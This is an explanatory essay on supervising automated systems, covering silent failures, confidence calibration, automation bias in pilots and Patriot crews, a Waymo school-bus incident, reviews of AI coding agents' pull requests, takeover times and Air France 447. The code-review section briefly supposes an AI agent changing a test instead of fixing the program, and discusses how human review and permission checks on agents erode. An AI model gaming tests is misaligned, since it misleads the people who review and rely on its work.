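Each scenario needs several runs if the machine's behavior varies. A machine that fails one run in five will pass a single run 80% of the time and six in a row 26% of the time. METR runs each task six times, which is enough to identify most tasks with mixed results but can miss occasional failures.

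The list will never be complete because, as Bainbridge pointed out, nobody can simulate an unknown fault. The company therefore has to add the failures it finds in service, and rerun the old scenarios after each software update in case a fix for one problem has created another.

### Recording requests for help and silent failures

In service as well as in testing, the company should keep separate counts of the requests that the machine makes and the failures that occur without one. Each situation has one of four outcomes:

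| | Machine asks for help | Machine does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Machine could solve it | Unnecessary request | Correct solution |
| Machine could not solve it | Useful request | Silent failure |

Requests for help are logged, but a silent failure can look like a correct solution in the log. *Behind Human Error* describes a device used in heart surgery that controlled the flow of drugs by counting drops. If it could not regulate the flow, it was supposed to stop and sound an alarm. In a series of incidents, it delivered drugs when it should have been off or halted, with little or no sign of the flow.

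The doctors saw the patients' condition change but did not realise that the device was the cause. They responded with other treatments and prevented any harm. A log of alarms would not have recorded the most dangerous part of these incidents. The alarms that did sound were also hard to interpret, because the device could show several messages for the same problem.

Bainbridge argued that automatic systems should fail obviously. People's performance tends to decline gradually under strain, which engineers have often counted as an advantage over machines. She warned against designing automation to do the same, because a gradual decline is harder for a supervisor to notice.

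To estimate how often silent failures occur, people have to check a random sample of the situations in which the machine did not ask for help. The sample has to be large if failures are rare. If one situation in 10,000 ends in a silent failure, people who check 1,000 a day will find one every ten days on average. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, they would have to check about 30,000 situations and find no failures. These figures hold only if the checkers recognise every failure they see.

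Checkers can find failures faster by focusing on the abnormal situations on the list. They can also look for signs of later trouble, such as a repair that somebody had to redo or a delivery that a customer reported missing. These searches give a biased estimate of the overall failure rate, so the company still needs the random sample.

A fall in requests for help can mean that the automation has improved or that more of its errors are going unnoticed. OpenAI reports that its researchers now post fewer questions in an internal technical support channel, and suggests that agents are solving more of these problems. That is plausible, particularly because the company found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel run by people. But the number of questions would also fall if researchers were accepting wrong answers from agents. Engineers can also reduce requests by programming a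 machine to ask for help less readily, but silent failures then increase.

### Testing whether confidence tracks accuracy

Some machines attach a confidence score to each answer and request help when the score is too low. This works only if the score tracks how often the machine is right. To test this, the company collects answers whose outcomes it can verify, groups them by score and compares each score with the share of correct answers in its group. Of 1,000 answers with a confidence of 95%, about 950 should be correct. If only 850 are, the machine makes three times as many errors as its scores imply.

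A confidence score may not be a probability. Woods observed that the scores in expert systems often only ranked the possibilities, while the display presented them as if the differences between scores were meaningful. A diagnosis scored 80 was more likely than one scored 40, but not necessarily twice as likely. Before a designer uses such a score to decide when the machine should signal for help, someone has to measure how often answers at each level are right.

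Designers should compare a machine's confidence with its accuracy separately for routine and abnormal situations. Suppose a machine gives 10,000 answers with 99% confidence, 9,900 of them in routine situations and 100 in abnormal ones. If it is right 99.5% of the time in routine situations and half the time in abnormal ones, it makes about 50 errors in each group. The total of about 100 errors is what 99% confidence predicts, so designers who looked only at the total would conclude that they could trust the confidence score, even though it is badly wrong in abnormal situations.

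Abnormal situations are rare, so it can take a long time to collect enough of them. With 100 cases and a measured accuracy of 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to reject a claim of 99% accuracy, but not to compare two machines whose accuracy differs slightly.

A confidence score can also match the machine's accuracy on average and still be useless for deciding when to ask a supervisor. If a machine is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every answer, the score does not show which answers to check. The designer therefore needs to try different thresholds and count the silent failures and unnecessary requests each produces. The right balance depends on how much harm a silent failure would do and how many requests the supervisors can handle.

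### How better coverage reduces practice

Closing gaps in the automation also changes the supervisors' work. Suppose a fleet faces 600,000 decisions a day and the automation handles 99.9% of them correctly, leaving 600 for people. If engineers raise that share to 99.99%, only 60 are left. Assume also that 70 supervisors share these cases equally and that there are 20 equally common kinds of problem.

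| | 99.9% coverage | 99.99% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Cases for people each day | 600 | 60 |
| Cases per supervisor each day | 8.6 | 0.86 |
| Average time before a supervisor sees the same kind of problem again | 2.3 days | 23 days |

An improvement of less than a tenth of a percentage point cuts each supervisor's caseload from about nine a day to fewer than one. The service is much better, because 540 more situations a day need no human help. But a supervisor who used to see each kind of problem about three times a week now sees it roughly once every three weeks. In a real fleet, some kinds would be much rarer than others, and many supervisors might never see the rarer ones.

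These figures are correct only if the machine requests help with every situation it cannot solve. If it requests help with 60 and fails silently in another 60, the true coverage is 99.98%, but a company that counts only requests will report 99.99%. Supervisors also get no practice from the silent failures unless somebody finds those failures and shows the supervisors what happened.

The company could give each supervisor as much practice as before by cutting the team from 70 to 7. Each would again handle about nine cases a day, but seven people would have little chance of coping with a surge like the one in the San Francisco blackout.

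Using quiet periods for simulated cases taken from the map of gaps can help keep both the staff and their skills. Bainbridge suggested using simulators to give operators experience of rare events known to the trainer but not the trainee. Since no simulator can include an unknown fault, she wanted the training to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence in the system. For the fleet in the example, eight simulated cases a day would bring each supervisor back to about nine cases a day. Some of the simulated cases should combine complications in ways the supervisor has not seen before.

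## Checking a machine's proposals and answering its questions

When a machine produces a confident proposal, such as a route, a diagnosis or a piece of code, the supervisor has to decide whether to accept it. When the machine cannot resolve something, it stops and sends the supervisor a question. A wrong proposal looks much like the many correct ones before it. When supervisors receive a question, they at least know the case is difficult, but the wording affects what they look at, and the machine may act on their answer immediately.

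### Automation bias

Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking other available evidence. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, like a doctor who prescribes the drug that the software recommends despite an allergy in the patient's notes. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the machine didn't flag. The doctor would make this error if she chose the drug herself and overlooked the allergy because the software gave no warning.

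People are poor judges of how they will respond to wrong advice. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false alert with an instruction to shut down an engine shut it down, yet in interviews the same pilots insisted that they would only have reduced it to idle. The mix of errors varies between experiments. Two aviation studies found more errors of commission than of omission, while another found an omission rate of 55% and no errors of commission. An assessor therefore has to test for both. The test also has to include people working without the machine, because some of those who make a mistake with it would have made the same mistake unaided.

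Accepting a machine's advice without checking it can produce more right decisions than checking it. If a machine makes 1,000 proposals and 950 are right, a supervisor who accepts them all makes 950 right decisions. A supervisor who corrects 30 of the 50 wrong proposals, but also replaces a tenth of the right ones with something worse, makes only 885. To improve on the machine, the second supervisor would have to spoil fewer than 30 of the 950 right proposals, or about 3%.

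The calculation changes if one mistake is more harmful than the other. Rejecting a good proposal may waste only a few minutes, while accepting a bad one could kill somebody. Either way, a test of supervisors has to include both correct and wrong proposals, and count how many of each they reject.

### Flight planners with a brittle adviser

Designers often rely on a person to catch a brittle system's mistakes. In *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) tested this safeguard with 30 airline pilots and 27 dispatchers, the airline staff who plan flights from the ground. They found that a computer's suggestion can significantly influence how people assess a situation and the alternatives if they see it early in their own evaluation.

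In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested 30 pilots who had flown an average of 9,300 hours for airlines. Each pilot had to reroute four simulated flights around bad weather using one of three versions of a planning tool, with ten pilots assigned to each version. In the first version, the pilot drew routes on a map and the computer calculated fuel and arrival times. The second could also propose a route on request, once the pilot had set limits on turbulence and rain. The third did all of this and also displayed a proposed route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one.

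The third flight tested the tool's main weakness: it treated weather forecasts as certain. The tool proposed an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that could easily have merged. One of the ten pilots who drew their own routes chose this path, compared with three of those who could ask for a proposal and four of those who received one automatically.

*An empirical evaluation of graphical interfaces to support flight planning* states that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan, but this ratio compares four pilots with one. If the design made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would still occur about 15% of the time. The pilots' comments and actions as they worked are better evidence than the count.

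Nine of the ten pilots who were automatically shown the computer's proposal worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of those who only drew routes. Several of the ten considered a western route but rejected it after seeing a forecast of moderate turbulence in the last third of the flight. They then went back to the computer's route without examining the storms on either side of it as closely. One said afterwards that he preferred the western route. Asking whether a supervisor considered an alternative is therefore a weak test, because the supervisor may have held the alternative to a stricter standard than the machine's proposal.

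The first flight helps explain why drawing a route made a difference. Pilots who drew their own had to choose each leg, and at one turning point they had to zoom in on a map that showed how close the shorter path came to the storm. Many then stayed further away in case the forecast was wrong. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 18 took its shorter path, and nearly all of those 18 looked only at the national map. Both paths were reasonable on that flight, but the pilots who drew their own saw the relevant evidence as they worked.

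Although the pilots were better at noticing what the computer's search left out, the computer was better at searching, and pilots who worked without its proposals sometimes chose worse routes. On the second flight, four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three of the pilots in that group had not looked at the map of winds. With the other two versions, 19 of the 20 pilots went north. On the third flight, one pilot who drew his own route went around the entire storm and used 24% more fuel than the better western route required.

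### A few seconds to check a classification

The pilots in this experiment had time to explore, but a Patriot crew in automatic mode has about 15 seconds to reject a launch. The system keeps a track, a continuous record of position and movement, for each object its radar detects, and classifies the object as, for example, an aircraft or a ballistic missile. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, attributes the Patriot's attacks on friendly forces to misclassified tracks, a problem it found particularly serious in the 2003 Iraq war. The aircraft lost included a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18.

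A crew in this position has to judge a classification mostly by using information from the system that produced it. If the computer labels an aircraft as a missile, rereading the label won't reveal the mistake. To check the label independently, the crew would need other evidence, such as the aircraft's flight plan or a report from another unit, and would have to get it within the 15 seconds.

In automatic mode, the system fires unless the crew objects in time, so a crew can make an error of commission by doing nothing, as when an uncertain operator lets the time run out without deciding to fire.

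An operator can also learn little about an individual classification from a good overall record. Imagine that the software recognises every missile and mistakes only one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile. If 5,000 friendly flights and 5 missiles pass through its range, it will report about 10 missiles, and half of them will be friendly aircraft, even though it will have classified 99.9% of the objects correctly. The operator needs to know how often a *missile* label is right under current conditions, and that depends on how many friendly aircraft are flying.

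The case for automatic engagement is still strong for the threat it was meant to meet. Hawley and colleagues report that Patriots running automatically under an operator's supervision successfully engaged Iraqi ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars, and they argue that there is no alternative to automated support against fast targets. A 15-second veto can help if the crew already knows which friendly aircraft are nearby, but it helps much less if the crew has to start finding out when the countdown begins.

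### A yes-or-no question about a school bus

A driverless car can often wait for an answer. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop in this situation. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

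Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car had gone by, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it did the same. Nobody crashed. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary report does not explain why the agent answered "No" or describe what the agent could see.

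The wording of the prompt may have contributed to the error, and designers can examine it without knowing the agent's reasons. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so a "No" could mean that either condition is absent or that the agent could not see any signals. An agent limited to two answers cannot report a blocked view or an unclear image.

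The prompt also left out the decision that depended on the answer: the agent had to classify a bus, and the car used the classification to determine whether to drive past. A person who had to decide whether the car should wait might look for children at the kerb, or consider why the car had stopped. A broader question would at least have made the consequence of the answer clear, though the NTSB account does not show that it would have produced a better answer.

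A safer design could ask about the bus and the signals separately, offer "can't tell" as an answer, and keep the car stationary unless the agent confirms that the signals are off. It could also state what the car will do next. These changes would make each request take longer and so require more staff. Designers could reserve them for questions where a wrong answer is dangerous.

How much evidence the car needs before it moves should depend on how bad each mistake would be. If passing a bus while children are boarding is 1,000 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the car should go only when the chance that the signals are active is below about 1 in 1,000. If the software initially puts that chance at 50% and agents answer such questions correctly 95% of the time, one "No" lowers it only to 5%, which is 50 times too high. A second independent "No" lowers it to about 1 in 360, and a third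 to well below the limit.

These numbers are assumptions, but they show why an agent who is usually right may not be reliable enough to release a stopped car. Waiting would often give better evidence than asking more agents, because a school bus eventually retracts its stop arms and drives away.

### Whether a vehicle can reject a wrong answer

All seven companies that wrote to Senator Edward J. Markey claimed that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk." Waymo made a weaker claim, that its driving system "can also reject [remote assistance] suggestions if it deems it appropriate." Markey's office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on these assurances.

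The case shows that Waymo's vehicles don't always reject unsafe advice. It doesn't show how often they fail to reject it, because nobody has published how many wrong answers vehicles received or how many they rejected. It also isn't direct evidence about the other companies' software.

More generally, the safeguard is likely to be weakest for the questions that vehicles most need people to answer. A vehicle can reject advice when it has good evidence of its own. For example, if an agent tells it to go forward and its sensors detect a pedestrian in the way, it can stay where it is. But a vehicle that asks whether a bus has active signals is uncertain about that fact, so it has little basis for rejecting the answer.

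Markey's office also asks whether a slow connection gave the agent outdated information. Waymo told the senator that the one-way delay for its agents in the United States is 150 milliseconds. A delay that short would hardly matter for a bus that stood still while four cars passed it, but the delay could have been much longer that morning. The office also asks whether the agent had a US driving licence, which the NTSB report does not mention.

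Software updates had not solved the problem either. On 10 December 2025, a month before the incident, Waymo had told the federal road-safety agency that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software. The agency was already investigating cars that passed school buses, and Austin's school district reported another case on 14 January.

A company can test its claim by replaying recorded scenes in a simulator and sending the vehicle deliberately wrong answers. It should report the results separately for questions where the vehicle has independent evidence and for those where it does not. A single average could hide the fact that a vehicle rejects nearly every instruction to hit an obstacle but accepts nearly every wrong statement about a bus.

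### Reviewing software agents' work

Programmers who use software agents mostly deal with proposals. An agent writes a change to a program and submits it as a pull request, which colleagues can examine before somebody merges it into the shared code. Agents can produce these changes faster than people can read them.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer had set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the monthly average per active developer had risen from 21.2 pull requests to 44.3, or 2.09 times the baseline, a ratio calculated from the 564 developers who were active in at least three months. Other things changed over the same period, and the researchers' more cautious estimate of the effect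 of using AI is 1.46 times.

The company's total volume of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, because it also had more developers, while the number of people reviewing grew only by a factor of 1.5. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. The table applies these percentages to 100 pull requests at the start and 310 at the end, assuming the figures for volume and review cover the same periods.

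| | At the start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers therefore commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold.

The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. They reasonably treat these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but neither rate measures how well people review.

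The merge rate depends on the reviewers' standards, so it can stay high because the code is good or because reviewers have become more lenient. A reversal happens only after somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo the change rather than repair it. Slow damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain, may never lead to a reversal.

A stable number of faults in service can also hide weaker review if the code improves at the same time. For example, if 10 of 100 changes are faulty and reviewers catch 6 of them, 4 get through. If an agent makes only 5 faulty changes in 100 and hurried reviewers catch 1 of them, the same number get through, but the company has lost most of its protection against a worse batch of code.

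As the company's developers used AI more, bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The extra fixes might have repaired old faults or new ones that the agents introduced, and He and colleagues could not tell which. They did find that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a fix than with a new feature.

Evidence from elsewhere doesn't support the claim that people simply approve agents' code without scrutiny. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that the share of pull requests with a human review was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-written ones, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Comments per thousand lines of code fell for both AI-written and other pull requests. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*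 (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied received more comments on average than those from people. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes also received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones. The main problem there seems to have been a shortage of reviewers' time, which affected everyone's code.

Reviewers may be choosing where to spend their time. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, among projects that sometimes merge without review, the rate of merging agents' changes without review was 69% for tests, 41% for reorganised code and 25% for bug fixes. The paper interprets this as a sign that projects judge which changes are risky. A project that skips reviews of tests could miss a case where an agent changed a test instead of fixing the program, even though tests may look harmless because they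 do not run in the finished product.

Agents also ask for permission before they run certain commands or change certain systems. The share of requests that users approve is easy to measure, but it doesn't show whether users read the requests. If 2 of 1,000 requests are harmful, a user who blocks only those two approves 99.8%, and one who clicks "yes" every time approves 100%. To tell these users apart, a company has to insert harmful requests into a protected copy of the system and count how many each user blocks.

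### Evidence on the remedies

Some experimental evidence supports asking people to make their own judgement before they see the advice. In the flight-planning study, fewer pilots chose the dangerous route when they had to draw their own, though the numbers were small. Letting pilots decide when to ask for a proposal seems to have helped little, since three of those ten chose the dangerous route, compared with four of those shown one automatically. A designer who wants an independent judgement probably has to make the supervisor record an answer before the advice appears.

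The flight-planning study did not test that sequence, but its results suggest including both steps. Pilots without proposals missed efficient routes, so they would probably have benefited from seeing the computer's suggestion after drawing their own. Recording the first answer also lets a company count how often the advice corrects a mistake and how often it makes a good decision worse. Medical advice software can do both, because wrong advice may lead doctors to change a correct decision. But the extra step takes time, and a programmer can't write a whole program before reviewing the agent's version. The programmer could instead write down what the change should do and which parts of the code it should affect, which would take less time.

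Another approach is to have the machine criticise a person's plan instead of proposing one. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang et al., 2024) cites research that attributes inappropriate reliance partly to systems that give a finished recommendation and don't address the rest of the person's decision-making. A critic leaves that work to the person, but the likely error changes from accepting a bad proposal to assuming a plan is sound because the machine didn't object. Although none of the three flight-planning tools worked this way, the third flight suggests how this error could occur. A critic that treated forecasts as certain would have objected to the turbulence on the better western route but not to the path between the storms.

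Showing evidence along with the advice has had mixed results. Some research has found that people adjust their reliance on a system when they understand how it reached its recommendation, but other research has found that more detail on the screen can increase automation bias. All the pilots could have looked closely at the storms, but most of those with a computer-generated route on the first flight did not. A more promising approach is therefore to show people evidence that could prove the proposal wrong at the point where they decide. For the pilots, that would have been a map of where the storms might go if the forecast was wrong. For a programmer, it might be a list of the tests that the agent had changed.

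Adding a second reviewer helps less than it would if the reviewers' misses were unrelated. If two reviewers each miss 30 of 100 faults, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss about 9. But if 20 of the faults are hidden from both because they rely on the same misleading test results, and each misses 10 of the other 80, both will miss about 21 of the 100. In experiments with flight crews, a second crew member did not reduce automation bias, and teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation had failed to detect. A second reviewer is more useful if they use different evidence and don't see the first reviewer's verdict. The same applies to an automated reviewer, especially if it runs on the same AI model that wrote the code.

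Making people accountable for the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias in one study. Training has had less consistent results. Some studies found that it reduced errors of commission but not of omission, while training for student pilots did reduce errors of omission. A rule that only requires proof of a check is unlikely to achieve much. Hawley and colleagues note that designers often make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but operators can write the entries without thinking about what they mean. Operators can also press a mandatory "approve" button without thinking about what they are approving.

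## Testing whether a person can take over in time

A supervisor may have to do a task by hand after rejecting a machine's proposal or when the machine stops. In a takeover, a person resumes a task that the automation was performing. Most experiments on takeovers measure how soon the person first touches the controls. But a person can touch the controls quickly and still lose control, so a test also has to measure what happens next.

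### The steps of a takeover

A driver might be reading while her car drives itself along a motorway when it sounds an alarm because a broken-down lorry is blocking the lane. She has to notice the alarm, understand the problem, decide whether to brake or change lanes, and act. Then she has to stabilise the car by bringing it to a safe speed and position and keeping it there.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, describe a similar sequence but count moving the hands and feet back to the controls as a separate step. Some researchers have timed when the driver's eyes move, and others when the eyes reach the road, when the hands reach the wheel, or when the driver first brakes or steers.

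The steps don't always happen in order. A driver may brake by reflex and see the lorry only afterwards, so her first action doesn't show that she has recovered situation awareness. It doesn't show that she is in control either. In some of the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, drivers who had little time or a high mental workload responded quickly but dangerously, braking hard or steering sharply.

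A tester should record when the person first acts, when they correctly understand the situation, and when they have the machine under stable control. Safety depends mainly on the last time, and the other two help explain why that time was short or long.

### Why monitoring leaves people unprepared

People often perform worse after a failure if they were monitoring a task than if they were doing it. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Bainbridge had attributed it to lost practice and a lack of up-to-date information. *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) reports an experiment on the problem in which an expert system helped people with a navigation task and then failed.

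After the system failed, people made decisions more slowly, and this slowdown was associated with low situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that awareness was most likely low because people had shifted from active to passive processing of information. How much control people kept while the system was working also made a major difference.

A person may be able to watch carefully and still be out of the loop. Someone watching a machine choose a route can follow every step without comparing the route with the alternatives, as they would have to if they were choosing it themselves. Camera footage of a driver looking at the road therefore doesn't show that she was ready to take over.

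### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of drivers resuming control of an automated car, with 4,556 participants in total. Nearly all used simulators. Takeover time ran from the alarm, or from the event if there was no alarm, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies reported 520 mean times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

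The table shows how much the average changed when experimenters varied one condition and kept the rest the same.

| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the car reached its limit | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Eyes closed before the takeover* | 1.19 seconds longer |
| Other traffic on the road* | 0.49 seconds longer |
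| Reading or watching something without holding it | 0.29 seconds longer |
| A takeover request, compared with none | 0.58 seconds shorter |
| A second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second shorter |
| A request by sound or vibration, compared with a visual one* | 1.41 seconds shorter |

*Five or fewer studies.

The first row shows that drivers with more time took longer to respond. Zhang and colleagues explain that people don't react as fast as they can when they don't need to, and may check the mirrors or adjust their seat first. In the slowest case, drivers had a 60-second countdown and took about 20 seconds on average. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that a short average response time is not necessarily a good design target, and that engineers should try to give drivers more time.

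The analysis found no consistent effect of age, even though older people generally react more slowly. Older drivers may compensate by being more cautious or less absorbed in other activities.

These averages are probably also too low, because they leave out drivers who never responded. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results cannot show how much time is safe, since crashes depend on the slowest drivers.

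A review by Liang (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, covers takeover performance as well as time. Liang credits the 2019 analysis by Zhang and colleagues with finding that longer time budgets generally lead to slower but better takeovers. That analysis measured only the time, and relies on an earlier review of eleven studies for the evidence that longer budgets improve takeovers.

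### Turning takeover times into a time budget

A time budget is how long a person has to take over after an alarm before it is too late. To set one, a designer needs to know how takeover times vary around the average. Human response times usually have a long tail of slow responses, which a log-normal distribution describes fairly well. In this distribution, the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve.

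Suppose takeover times have a median of 2.5 seconds and their logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.5. A budget of 5 seconds is twice the median, and its distance from the median in standard deviations is:

ln(5 / 2.5) / 0.5 = 1.39

If takeover times follow a bell curve, about 8% of takeovers would exceed 5 seconds. A fleet with 1,000 takeovers a day would have about 80 late ones.

| Time budget | Takeovers that exceed it |
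|---|---|
| 2.8 seconds (the mean) | 40% |
| 5 seconds | 8% |
| 7 seconds | 2% |
| 8 seconds | 1% |
| 10 seconds | 0.3% |

A time budget equal to the mean takeover time would be too short for two takeovers in five. Zhang and colleagues cite one review that considered less than 7 seconds insufficient for a fully distracted driver and another that considered 10 seconds adequate. In this example, even 10 seconds would be too short for about one takeover in 360.

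The figures in the example are assumed, but their spread is plausible. In 14 studies that reported both a mean and a median, the mean was about 12% higher than the median, compared with 13% in the example. The real tail could be worse, because a curve fitted to alert volunteers in a simulator can't predict how often a driver falls asleep.

Conditions that slow people down increase the share of very slow takeovers proportionally more than they increase the average takeover time. Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the studies and estimated that using a handheld device made takeovers about 26% slower. If everyone in the example slowed by that much, the share taking more than 5 seconds would rise from 8% to 18%.

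The budget also has to leave time to stabilise the machine. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) when its sensors detect a stopped lorry 150 metres ahead. At that speed, it will hit the lorry in 5 seconds. Hard braking, at 6 metres per second squared, takes 75 metres to stop the car. The driver therefore has to start braking within 2.5 seconds, the time the car takes to cover the other 75 metres. Half the drivers in the example would be too slow and would hit the lorry unless they could steer around it. For 99% of drivers to stop in time, the sensors would have to detect the lorry from about 315 metres away.

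Drivers might respond faster when they see a lorry close ahead, so a designer cannot assume that takeover times from a test that gives them plenty of time apply to an urgent one, or the reverse. The test has to give people the same amount of time to take over as they will have in service.

### Acting on the wrong mode

A person who takes over also needs to know what the automation is still doing. A mode error occurs when someone does what would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* treats this as a joint breakdown in which the person loses track of the mode and the machine responds differently to the same input in different modes.

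Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, explain why keeping track of a system's mode gets harder as automation does more. A simple device such as an early word processor changes mode only when its user acts. An aircraft's flight management system, which can fly a programmed route, may also change mode when it reaches a target altitude or detects an unsafe condition. The pilot can therefore be wrong about the current mode even without having changed any settings.

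In one experiment, 20 airline pilots flew a simulated Boeing 737. Just before take-off, the experimenters asked the pilots how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the pilot has to disconnect the autothrottle, which controls engine power, because otherwise it pushes the levers forward again after the pilot pulls them back. Sixteen of the 20 left this step out. Of the four who included it, one thought it was just standard procedure and didn't know what would happen without it.

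Some of the pilots said afterwards that they could have held the levers back by hand. That would work, but Sarter and Woods doubted that people who did not expect the levers to move would think of it in time.

Sarter and Woods also describe a crash at Bangalore in 1990. The pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. At that point, the selection also switched the automation to a mode that let the engines idle and kept up speed by descending steeply. In their account, the crew discovered this 10 seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover from idle.

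Similar displays can also cause mode errors. The Airbus A320 used the same display for setting a descent by vertical speed or by angle. SA Technologies lists the 1992 A320 crash at Strasbourg as a possible example, in which the crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet a minute when they wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees.

*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* traces mode problems to difficulty identifying the current mode, understanding what the automation is doing in it, and predicting what comes next. A test can check whether a person can do each of these. It should also include takeovers in which only part of the automation disconnects, because a person who believes everything is now under manual control may work against the part still running.

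### Air France flight 447

On the evening of 31 May 2009, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. A few hours later it was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet on autopilot. At about 2:02 a.m. UTC, the captain left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots remained at the controls.

At 2:10:05, the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The airspeed readings had become wrong, probably because ice crystals had blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure it. The flight controls also switched to a backup mode without the usual protection against a stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

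The copilot who was flying said "I have the controls" almost at once. The aircraft was rolling to the right. He corrected the roll while pulling the nose up abruptly and too far for that altitude. A stall warning sounded briefly. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other copilot said they had lost the speeds.

He then read out messages from the aircraft's warning display, but none explicitly reported unreliable airspeed. One gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested that flying too fast was the main danger. He noticed they were climbing and told his colleague several times to descend. The flying copilot lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing.

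The stall warning started again 46 seconds after the disconnection and continued for 54 seconds. The copilot who was flying selected full thrust and kept raising the nose. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, lost speed and began to fall. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that the pilots never mentioned the warning, the shaking that accompanies a stall, or the stall itself.

About a minute after the disconnection, all three speed readings agreed again, but the crew still did not work out what was happening. The captain returned about half a minute later and found the aircraft dropping at about 10,000 feet a minute. He had not seen how the descent began, and the copilots told him they had lost control and had tried everything.

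At about the same time, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air became so steep that the speed readings failed again and the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the copilot who was flying later lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the readings returned and the warning restarted. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

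The crew noticed the disconnection and took manual control within seconds, so a test that measured only the first reaction would have recorded a success. But they failed to understand the situation or stabilise the aircraft, and by the end of the first minute it was outside its safe flight limits.

Several things made the diagnosis difficult. An alarm for departing from the set altitude sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. The flight director, a display that shows a pilot where to point the nose, disappeared and then came back with instructions to pitch up, which the flying copilot may have followed. He later said he thought they were going fast, so he may also have taken the noise and shaking as signs of excessive speed.

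The crew had practised flying with unreliable airspeed a few months earlier, but that exercise had not produced the stream of warning messages they now faced. They never called for the procedure they had practised. Crews on other airliners that lost their speed readings while cruising did not use the emergency manoeuvre either, and almost all who heard a stall warning found it surprising and irrelevant.

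AVweb reports that Airbus and Air France had recognised the underlying fault in the probes and begun to change them on 30 May, two days before the crash. The European regulator had confirmed how serious probe icing could be but decided not to make the change mandatory.

### Which skills fade

Air France 447 raises the question of whether pilots who rely on automation forget how to fly. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. They averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, but only two said they practised at least sometimes with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

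The 16 pilots' manual control was a little rusty but mostly intact. They seldom strayed from their course, though in one condition they missed 12 of 32 speed targets while climbing away from an abandoned landing. They had more trouble navigating without the flight computer. They could operate the older radio equipment, but some forgot to check the chart or lost track of what came next. Six flew the wrong heading after the abandoned landing, and only one completed the whole exercise without a navigation error.

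The experimenters also introduced three instrument failures without warning and secretly disabled the alerts that would normally have reported them. A second pilot was in the cockpit but had been told not to point out problems or suggest solutions.

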